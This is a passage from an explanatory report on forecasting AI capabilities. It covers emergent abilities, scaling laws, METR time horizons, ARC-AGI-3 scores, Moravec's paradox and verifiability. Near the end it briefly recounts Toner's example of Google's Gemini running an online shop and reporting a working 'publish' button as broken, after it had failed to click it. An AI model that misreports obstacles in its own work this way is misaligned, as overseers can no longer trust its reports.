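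The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 is a bad one, even if the person who takes it happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so it can learn to judge by the outcome instead of the odds. Before GPT-4, larger models made this mistake more often than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

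### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that many abilities can't be forecast from smaller models. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score for such an ability stays near zero, or near the level of random guessing, and then rises steeply.

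One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and used roughly five times as much computing power. So even for the same test, there was no single threshold a forecaster could look up. Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower the threshold.

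The Word in Context test shows how easily a flat trend can be misread. The model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance with a design similar to GPT-3's and about eight times the computing power. GPT-3's developers were much more cautious than Dreyfus had been about chess, but they too suspected that a new idea was needed when a larger model was enough.

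Rylan Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offer a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model earns credit only if all 20 are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of success is p²⁰.

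| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the final score, while a smaller improvement, from 95% to 99%, adds 46. Someone who sees only the final score would think the model had suddenly learned the task, though its accuracy on each step had been improving all along.

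Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a gradual rise. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claimed examples came. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules: an exact match with the correct answer, and picking the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

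Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They measured the loss on six of the emergent tasks and found that it fell while the scores stayed flat. But they noted that this does not show the model size at which scores will start to rise, or why the quality of a model's intermediate steps should itself jump. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think the 2023 paper fully refutes the idea of emergence.

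All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Most of the capability milestones in earlier sections are all-or-nothing. Counting correct digits helps a researcher see progress early, but someone who needs the right total on an invoice still has to wait for the jump in fully correct answers.

### From an explanation to a date

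A forecaster who accepts the 20-step explanation still needs to know how many steps a task has, how often a model gets each step right, and how fast that rate is improving. Small errors in these estimates can add up to a predicted date that is far off.

Suppose models now get 80% of steps right and the error rate halves every year. To have an even chance of completing a 20-step task, a model needs an error rate of about 3.4%, which models will reach in about two and a half years. If the task turns out to have 40 steps, they will need another year. If the error rate halves only every two years, the 20-step task takes about five years and the 40-step task about seven. The forecaster's explanation is right in all four cases, but the predicted dates differ by up to four and a half years.

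The current score is little help in choosing between them. With 80% accuracy on each step, a model completes about 1% of the tasks, so on a test of 50 such tasks it will score zero more often than not. A model half as likely to complete each task will usually also score zero.

Multiple-choice results are hard to predict for a different reason: the scoring weakens their correlation with computing power. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, was strongly correlated with computing power. The share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell further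 when they marked answers simply as right or wrong.

A model's score is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 2% while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.5% to 3%, the model has become better at predicting the right answer but now picks the wrong one. Switching to the Brier score, which is smoother, did not restore the lost correlation, so a smoother score can make a jump disappear without making the result easier to predict.

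### Looking for signs in weaker models

Researchers have tried several ways to forecast an ability before ordinary scores show it.

One approach is to pool results from many models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Ruan proposes that a few underlying abilities explain most scores, and that developers differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. Ruan reports that several supposedly emergent abilities then follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from small models, and that scores on simpler tests precisely predict how well GPT-4 does as an agent, working through a task in many actions.

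Another method is to train small models briefly on the task. This makes the jump appear in smaller models, where researchers can measure it and then estimate how large a model would have to be to show it without the extra training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits the method to Snell and colleagues and says it can predict the jump up to four times earlier than older methods, measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a fourfold lead gives about a year's warning.

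A third approach uses loss as the measure of progress. In 2024 Du and colleagues claimed that abilities become predictable, but only once the loss has fallen below some threshold. This helps a developer whose models have already crossed the threshold, but it doesn't help much with an ability that no model has yet, because nobody knows where the threshold is. The link between loss and ability also seems to hold only between models trained on the same data, a condition that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) draws from earlier work, and outsiders usually don't know what data a company used.

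*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most promising attempt, because it deals directly with scores near zero. The researchers make a test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, for example with half of the words hidden. Small models that fail the real test can then solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer. The researchers fit one S-curve to model size and amount of help together, then use it to predict how a large model will score with no help.

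They tried this on school mathematics problems, using a series of models trained the same way. The largest model scored 25.9%. A hinted law based only on models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary law based on the same models missed by 13. Across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

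Two things limit the method's usefulness for forecasting. It needs either a correct solution to reveal or a stronger model to give hints, so it can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, on the grounds that the prediction would be trivial. Those cases would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

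*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) looked inside the models instead. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point and watched for the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous word, always has to form first. When it formed predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability sooner, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. The paper is a single-author preprint about tiny models, and the method works only if somebody already knows which component to look for, which nobody does for an ability like proving an important theorem.

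### How often do the fits hold?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported successful scaling laws. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) rose smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, bounced around, or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on a common-sense test moved in no consistent direction in one project but followed a clean line in another, where the models had a different number of answers to choose from. A reading test seemed to show no trend in one project, but only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Measuring loss on a different text could even reverse which training data looked better.

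The 39% comes from one set of fairly small models, so it is not a general success rate for scaling laws, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) provides some evidence for that. A neural network trained to continue a model's past scores missed by 2.0 percentage points on average across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. But a method with a low average error can still miss badly on the one task where scores are about to rise sharply. The network also relies on a model's earlier scores, which provide little information if they are all close to zero.

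### Two curves through the same points

Scores on a test often follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. The usual formula is

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(t−m)))

where t is the year, m is the year in which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. A forecaster who wants a date is really asking for m.

Here are two invented curves, one with k = 2.25 and m = 4 and the other with k = 0.9 and m = 7. The scores are rounded to whole numbers because the test has 100 questions.

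| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Gentle curve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 50 |

A forecaster in year 2 has three scores, which fit both curves equally well even though the curves reach 50% three years apart. The difference is visible by year 3, but the steep curve reaches 50% only a year later. The real curve might also level off at 30%, and the early scores would look the same.

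The same thing happened with a real test in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple game-like environments whose rules the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.37%, according to the first version of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. A revision in April gave 0.50% for a different model. A forecaster who mistook this correction for progress would have thought scores had risen by a third in a month.

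On 24 July the foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the other models' scores. A graph that used the 99.9% would show a rise of about 70 points in six weeks, but more than half of that rise would come from the change of harness.

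An S-curve through the standard scores of 0.50% in late March and 30.2% in late July gives about 66% for early September, close to the 62.7% that Astra scored. But this calculation was made afterwards, on one test, with models from two companies, and it forecasts only six weeks ahead.

Forecasters could not have drawn this curve in March, because they could not infer from a score of 0.5% how steep progress would be. If progress had been half as steep, the best score in July would have been around 4%, and the curve would have reached 50% in January 2027 instead of August 2026. The forecasters who expected 12.7% on the MATH benchmark in 2022 were in much the same position. AlQuraishi was in a better position because protein scores were already in the middle of their range when he extrapolated.

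### METR's time horizon

One way round the problem is to measure something that has no maximum. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, since the formula gives 50% when t = h. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

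A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. An early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but just over three hours at 80%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard when it says that AI agents can "reliably" do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

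Plotted against time, the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which makes it easy to extrapolate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Five more doublings would bring this to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. The date depends on which part of the past one extends:

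| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | A month's work at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, close to the one in the middle row. People who agree on the data, the method and the milestone can still give dates about a year and a half apart. The expert panel that forecast time horizons in 2026 probably faced a similar choice.

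### Why the trend got steeper

The change of pace around 2024 coincides with a new way of training models. Until then, developers improved language models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power, the process described by the original scaling laws. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's exam performance seemed to come mostly from this initial training, and that later reinforcement learning from human ratings made little difference.

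Companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024. Developers train these with reinforcement learning too, but reward them for reaching correct answers and let them write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including using more computing power for each answer, and that the gains have been particularly large for complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

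The 20-step example shows how this can break a trend. A model that gets 90% of steps right has a 12% chance of completing the task. If it learns to check its work and correct half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95% and its chance of completing the task rises to 36%. Its loss after the initial training hasn't changed, so a forecaster who used that loss, or the computing power that went into that training, would have expected no improvement.

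There had been hints that something like this might work. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that asking a model to reason step by step helped with mathematical word problems only in very large models, at around 100 billion parameters, so the method was itself an emergent ability. But no one could tell from this how much reinforcement learning would improve step-by-step reasoning, or when.

It is hard to say how much of the faster pace is due to reasoning models, because companies were also spending more on everything else. A trend that sped up because of a new method may slow down when that method stops producing gains. The 89-day doubling time comes from about two years of data, so it is weak evidence of how long a period of faster progress lasts.

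### The end of the ruler

Some of the change in pace may also come from changes in measurement. METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both sets. A doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 120 days on the old scale would become about 100 days on the new one with no change in the models. With only seven systems, the estimate is uncertain, ranging from almost no difference to nearly 1.4. In March, METR also corrected its method of fitting the curve, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

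A more basic limit is the length of the tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the tests don't reach the point where its success rate falls to 50%, so the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, but it first has to pay skilled people to do them, and timing even one person on a month-long task is expensive.

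According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach saturation, the point where top scores are too near the maximum to separate systems, within two years of release. FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted little more than a year. Forecasters then have to connect results from the old test to results from a new one, and the switch can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

Other gaps in the public record keep outsiders from properly fitting a scaling law for time horizons, even if one exists. Costa collected data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 but found both training computing power and a METR horizon for only seven. Companies had published no usable figure for the computing power of 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026. The open models had those figures but no horizon. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is an early example of such a gap. It shows the company's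 forecasts on a scale where GPT-4's computing power equals 1, but doesn't disclose the actual amount.

METR also produced most of the evidence, 52 of the 71 measurements (73%) in Costa's audit. Costa chose which systems to include, so this share is not representative of all AI testing. But the 52 results come from the same tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent checks would. If those tasks happen to suit language models, all 52 results will be too high.

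### How long is not which

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would predict only the length of the software tasks AI will be able to do. We could know that AI will do software tasks that take a person a week and still not know whether it will do a week of nursing, negotiation or plumbing.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons from other groups' tests. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and mathematics, though they were growing at a similar rate. The equivalent measure for Tesla's driving software was growing much more slowly. The ratios are rough, since METR often had to guess how long the tasks would take people. But at a doubling time of four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times would mean that AI could do an hour of clicking through forms about two years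 later than an hour of programming.

Some abilities don't fit on a scale based on how long tasks take people. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture, which takes a person seconds. If length were a good guide to difficulty, counting objects would have been among the first things AI could do. Folding a shirt also takes a person less than a minute, but robots are still slower at it than a shop employee.

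A trend in time horizons is therefore most useful for forecasting longer versions of tasks already known to resemble those in METR's set. For a different kind of task, the forecaster must first estimate how far AI's performance on it lags behind its performance on programming, which the trend line doesn't show.

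## Can the features of a task show how soon AI will do it?

When AI can't do a task at all, a forecaster has no trend to extend. Some researchers therefore try to judge how hard the task is for a machine from features of the task, such as how people came to be good at it or how easy it is to check an answer.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known attempt starts from an observation by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalled that some creators of reasoning programs had suspected robotics was behind because less able people worked on it.

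Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because they have inherited excellent equipment for it.

Erdil thinks a skill's age alone can't be the explanation, because communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Being a good communicator was little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

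He also explains that evolution could have improved only how the brain is built and how it learns. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so each person learns the rest in a lifetime. People should therefore have very good learning algorithms for old and valuable skills, and AI developers may find those algorithms hard to match.

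Erdil suggests measuring how far evolution has perfected a skill by how much people differ at it. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, but the best mathematicians are many times as productive as typical ones. If the best person far outperforms the median person after the same training, evolution has probably not perfected the skill, and AI should acquire it sooner.

The evolutionary account correctly puts chess before conversation and conversation before housework, but it doesn't fit vision. Sight is far older than language, yet programs learned to recognize objects in photographs about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, and that people stopped using it after the breakthrough of 2012. Erdil can answer that developers had millions of photographs to train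 on, but then the amount of data explains the order at least as well as evolution does.

The essay's main objection is that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. People and computers can both easily judge how bright an image is, and both find it hard to predict share prices. Researchers find neither kind of task interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and any list of those will seem to confirm the paradox. Its other objection is that reasoning is easy for computers only where the rules are fixed, as in chess. Reasoning in law or science takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for them.

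Two studies from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people with three AI models on 100 puzzles of five kinds. It estimated difficulty for people from how long they took to answer correctly, and for models from how much reasoning text they produced. Among puzzles of the same kind, the two measures agreed well, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest and the models the least work, while mazes took the models the most. With only five kinds of puzzle, two can be enough to make the overall correlations negative. Both people and models could solve the puzzles reliably, so the study measured effort and not what AI is unable to do.

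The other study, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), tested AI agents on long tasks that involve operating a computer. Of the tasks that should take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, compared with 44% of those that should take less than half an hour. Tasks that were harder for people were usually harder for AI too, the opposite of what the paradox suggests. But the agents still failed many of the tasks that were easy for people because they had trouble seeing and handling what was on the screen.

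How hard a task is for people seems to be a fair guide to how hard it will be for AI when comparing similar tasks, but a poor one when comparing different kinds. A forecaster can expect a large maze to be harder for AI than a small one, but can't tell from human performance whether AI will manage mazes before arithmetic.

### The brain as proof

Any mental task that people do is possible for some physical system, since the brain does it. Erdil uses this to put an upper limit on what a machine would need:

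- about 10¹⁵ operations a second, his estimate of what the brain performs;
- about 10²⁴ operations for learning, because a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30 and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴;
- as much data as a person takes in over the same period;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with a search equivalent to far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

The last figure comes from physical limits on how much useful computation could have taken place during evolution. Developers began training models with more than 10²⁴ operations around 2023, and Erdil thinks they can now meet the first three conditions for most tasks but still lack the algorithm.

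He then estimates the chance that they will find it by 2030. He puts the computing power that developers have used so far, in total, at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. A thousandfold rise is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the algorithm is equally likely to turn up in each order of magnitude between today's total and 10⁴⁵, the chance is

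3 / (45 − 30) = 3/15 = 20%

or, starting from the lower total,

3 / (45 − 26) = 3/19 ≈ 16%.

Erdil halves the 20% to allow for mistakes in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The starting point makes little difference to the answer, but the assumption of an even spread makes a great deal. Here is the same calculation from 10³⁰ with other assumptions:

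| How likely the algorithm is to turn up at each point before 10⁴⁵ | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Equally likely in every order of magnitude | 20% |
| Most likely at the start, falling steadily to zero at 10⁴⁵ | 36% |
| Least likely at the start, rising steadily from zero | 4% |
| Equally likely at every single operation | about one in a trillion |

Nobody has evidence that would decide between the first three rows. The last row is implausible because it assumes that the search will almost certainly need close to the maximum, but it also spreads the probability "evenly". The calculation also assumes that developers use all their computing power to search for better algorithms, although much of it goes into training and running models with existing algorithms.

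Other forecasts based on the brain also depend heavily on their assumptions. Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed one in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* quotes her as saying that she later revised it largely because of more thought and discussion, not because of events.

The method also gives one probability for human abilities as a whole, so it can't show which task AI will do first. Erdil draws on Moravec to argue that AI should first match people at tasks where it has much more data than a person and where the brain's algorithm is not especially good. The brain is also proof only that the tasks people can do are possible. Nobody can tell a protein's folded shape by looking at its amino acid sequence, so this argument would have given no reason to expect AlphaFold 2.

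### Answers that are easy to check

A newer approach is based on verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. Checking a finished Sudoku takes seconds, much less time than solving it, while testing a new diet takes years, even if it took only a moment to invent.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, who also led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, lists five properties that help:

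- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
- checking an answer takes seconds;
- a computer can check many answers at once;
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer;
- the check can rank answers, not just pass or fail them.

Quick checks matter because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so something has to score every attempt. A model can make millions of attempts in training if each check takes a second, but hardly any if each takes a month.

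Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that the model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is no success to reinforce (*Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*). In older research, programs often made no visible progress for a long time and then improved steeply. Language models usually avoid this delay because they already know a lot about most tasks. A program that plays Go against itself avoids it too, since one side always wins. But on a task where every attempt fails, even a perfect checker is of little use, and a forecaster can't tell how long the failures will last.

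In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar proposal based on verifiability, which he describes as how far an AI can "practice" something (quoted in Willison 2025). The AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts and receive a reward for good ones. In the full post, reprinted by MarketNews, Karpathy contrasts this with ordinary software, which automates whatever people can specify. His condition, that someone can recognize a good result, is much easier to meet than the one Autor and colleagues used in 2003, that someone can write down the rules for the task.

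Wei's law also holds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This claim has no deadline, so no result could contradict it. An unsolved task might be impossible or might just need more time. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei does give a rough deadline, expecting AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". But if such a problem remained unsolved, he could still argue that it wasn't solvable.

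A problem can be hard to solve even when its solutions are easy to check. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* mentions the thousands of problems known as NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of them, but there are strong mathematical reasons to think that no method can quickly solve every large case.

### Is progress faster where checking is cheap?

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who design benchmarks choose tasks that are easy to verify. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) tells them to reject any task that a program can't grade reliably, such as "make this game more fun". So there are few scores from hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

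Comparisons within a single field are better evidence, because the data, models and funding are more alike. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, finds that how easily a result can be checked matters more than how difficult the task is. AI systems are strong, and improving fast, where a program either runs or crashes and tests either pass or fail. They are less dependable where a result can look fine but take a lot of work to check, as when someone must judge whether documentation is accurate or whether a set of tests would catch real faults. The review adds that there is less evidence on such work, so part of the difference could come from poor measurement.

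Progress in theoretical research can also be fast where a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). An expert still has to judge whether a result is new or explains anything.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested part of the mechanism by having language models check answers. Checking helped most on problems such as Sudoku and contest mathematics, where the models were better at checking than at solving. It helped less with recalling facts, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

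There are exceptions in both directions. Chatbots could write a decent school essay by 2023, although nobody has an easy and reliable test of a good essay. Operating a computer is often easy to check, because a program can test whether a form has gone through, yet Douglas said in 2025 that he had expected AI to be better at it by then. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes how Google's Gemini model tried to run an online shop and reported that the "publish" button was broken, when the button worked and Gemini had failed to click on it.

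Verifiability can also change. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Developers also increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work against written criteria. To predict whether legal arguments will become checkable, a forecaster has to predict how good those AI graders will be, which is itself a forecast of AI ability.

### Data, simulation and room for error

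The supply of data helps explain why AI can write essays. Language models learned to write by imitating vast amounts of human writing, which required no checker. Karpathy recognizes imitation as another way to learn, though he considers it weaker. Folding laundry is hard to learn by either imitation or practice, because the internet holds few records of how a hand moves when it folds a shirt, and a robot practising on real shirts can make only a few attempts an hour.

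Simulation can make practice much cheaper. A computer can reproduce Go exactly, so only the computing budget limits how many games a program can play. Cloth, customers and hospital wards are harder to reproduce. But if skills learned in games and simulations carry over well to messier work, such as booking flights, a task could become feasible without its own simulator. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggests checking whether such skills carry over as a way to test her disagreement with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about how fast AI can advance.

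A task's tolerance for error has more effect on when people will use AI for it than on when a laboratory can demonstrate it. A bad first draft wastes a few minutes, but a driving error can kill someone. Toner adds that in some settings, such as warfare or any service open to hackers, people try to make the AI fail.

She also asks whether anyone can give the model the information it needs. A programming project is already text, but a colleague of hers who manages finances at Georgetown University has to use several awkward websites and know which instructions are out of date and whom to call for an exception. The work is not especially demanding intellectually, but most of what it requires isn't written down in one place.

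### Six tasks, looking back

This table applies the criteria to six tasks from earlier sections.

| Task | Old human skill? | Cheap to check? | Examples and practice | Effort by large laboratories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No | Yes, the rules decide the winner | Unlimited games against itself | High | 2016 |
| Protein structure | Not a human skill | Only if experimenters have found the structure | A large public archive | High | 2020 |
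| School essays | Fairly new | No | Vast amounts of writing | High for language in general | 2023 |
| Olympiad mathematics | No | Final answers and formal proofs, yes; proofs in words, less so | Many past problems | High | 2025 |
| Folding laundry | Yes | Partly, but each attempt is slow | Few recordings; cloth is hard to simulate | Growing | Not shown at a shop employee's speed |
| Angry Birds | Partly | Yes, by the score | Unlimited practice on invented levels | Low | Not shown |

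Go fits every criterion, and AI is late to laundry for the reasons Moravec and Wei would give. But AI wrote good essays about two years before it reached the gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics. A ranking of the six tasks based only on how easily a computer can check the answers would have put essays last and Angry Birds near the top.

Protein structure prediction is harder to classify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives it as an example of easy verification. Verification is easy for proteins with known structures, but checking a prediction for a new protein may take months in a laboratory. In a blog post, Kim separates problems whose answers can be checked on their own from problems that need stored answers to check against. AlphaFold 2 depended on stored answers, which experimenters had spent decades collecting.

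Even when a task fits the criteria, they don't show when AI will be able to do it. Go already had exact rules and a clear winner in 1997, when Hut thought computers might need another hundred years to beat humans at it. By 2016, the methods and computing power had changed. A task's features might help a forecaster predict the order in which AI will be able to do tasks, but most of those features stay the same for decades.

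The table's entries also come from someone who already knows the results. In 2016 a careful forecaster could have argued that olympiad proofs need sudden insight and an expert to judge them, or that essays need common sense. Either argument would have been a good reason to predict that AI would take a long time to do the task. With only six tasks and four criteria, it is also easy to find some combination of criteria that fits all the results.

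### What laboratories choose to work on

Angry Birds has almost all the features that should make a game easy for AI, but no large laboratory is interested in winning it. In a 2026 talk, according to notes on MarketNews, Karpathy named "training attention" as a second influence on what AI does well, alongside verifiability. His example is chess. OpenAI's models improved sharply at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to a decision to add a large collection of chess games to the training data.

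That choice depends on money as well as on the task. Douglas describes a trade-off between paying for more computing power, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds, and paying people to break the task into steps and design rewards for each. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that start-ups now build imitation workplaces for training AI, with an email inbox and a web browser, and that Meta records its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for the same purpose. A company will pay for this if the work is valuable enough, even when the task is hard to check, but may ignore an easy task that nobody would pay for.

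Effort therefore needs its own forecast when the question is about a demonstration, though not when it is only about feasibility.

Differences in effort also make it harder to tell whether AI improves faster at tasks that are easy to verify. Laboratories prefer tasks that are cheap to check, because they get more progress for the same money, and they have a special interest in programming because their own staff do it every day. AI may have improved quickly at programming because code is checkable, because companies spent so much on it, or both. Even comparing tasks within programming doesn't fully separate these explanations, since companies can also concentrate on the checkable parts of the job.

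### Rankings made in advance

A ranking published before the results are known avoids the problem of hindsight. Erdil made one in December 2024, without dates or standards of performance, for which tasks AI would partly or fully automate first:

| Erdil's ranking | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Earlier: abstract parts of mathematics and science | Very strong in mathematics; less clear in other sciences |
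| Earlier: software engineering | AI writes much of the code at some leading companies; people still direct the work |
| Earlier: novels, music and digital art | AI images and songs are common; the quality of its novels is disputed |
| Earlier: substantial parts of senior management | Little good evidence |
| Later: car repair, plumbing and surgery | People still do nearly all of it |

The order has held up so far, but this was not a hard test. AI was already much better at mathematics and code than at plumbing in 2024, so a forecaster who ranked tasks by AI's performance at the time would have got those right too.

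Management is a better test, because AI had no strong record there. Toner describes a discouraging early experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop for its employees. Claude failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. However, the experiment used an older model, and running a small shop is different work from senior management.

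Correctly predicting the order in which AI will master tasks also doesn't guarantee correct timing. In an Epoch AI discussion of timelines, a speaker who appears to be Erdil says he had been too pessimistic about mathematics, having expected AI to take perhaps twice as long as it did to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Douglas made a more precise forecast in May 2025, predicting that within about a year AI agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of quite competent independent work. The time horizons METR reported for Claude Mythos in May 2026 support this forecast, even at the stricter 80% success rate, though METR's tasks are probably tidier than most engineering jobs. His success is only modest evidence for ranking tasks by their features, because he was working on the methods that produced the improvement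 and was forecasting faster progress on something AI could already partly do.

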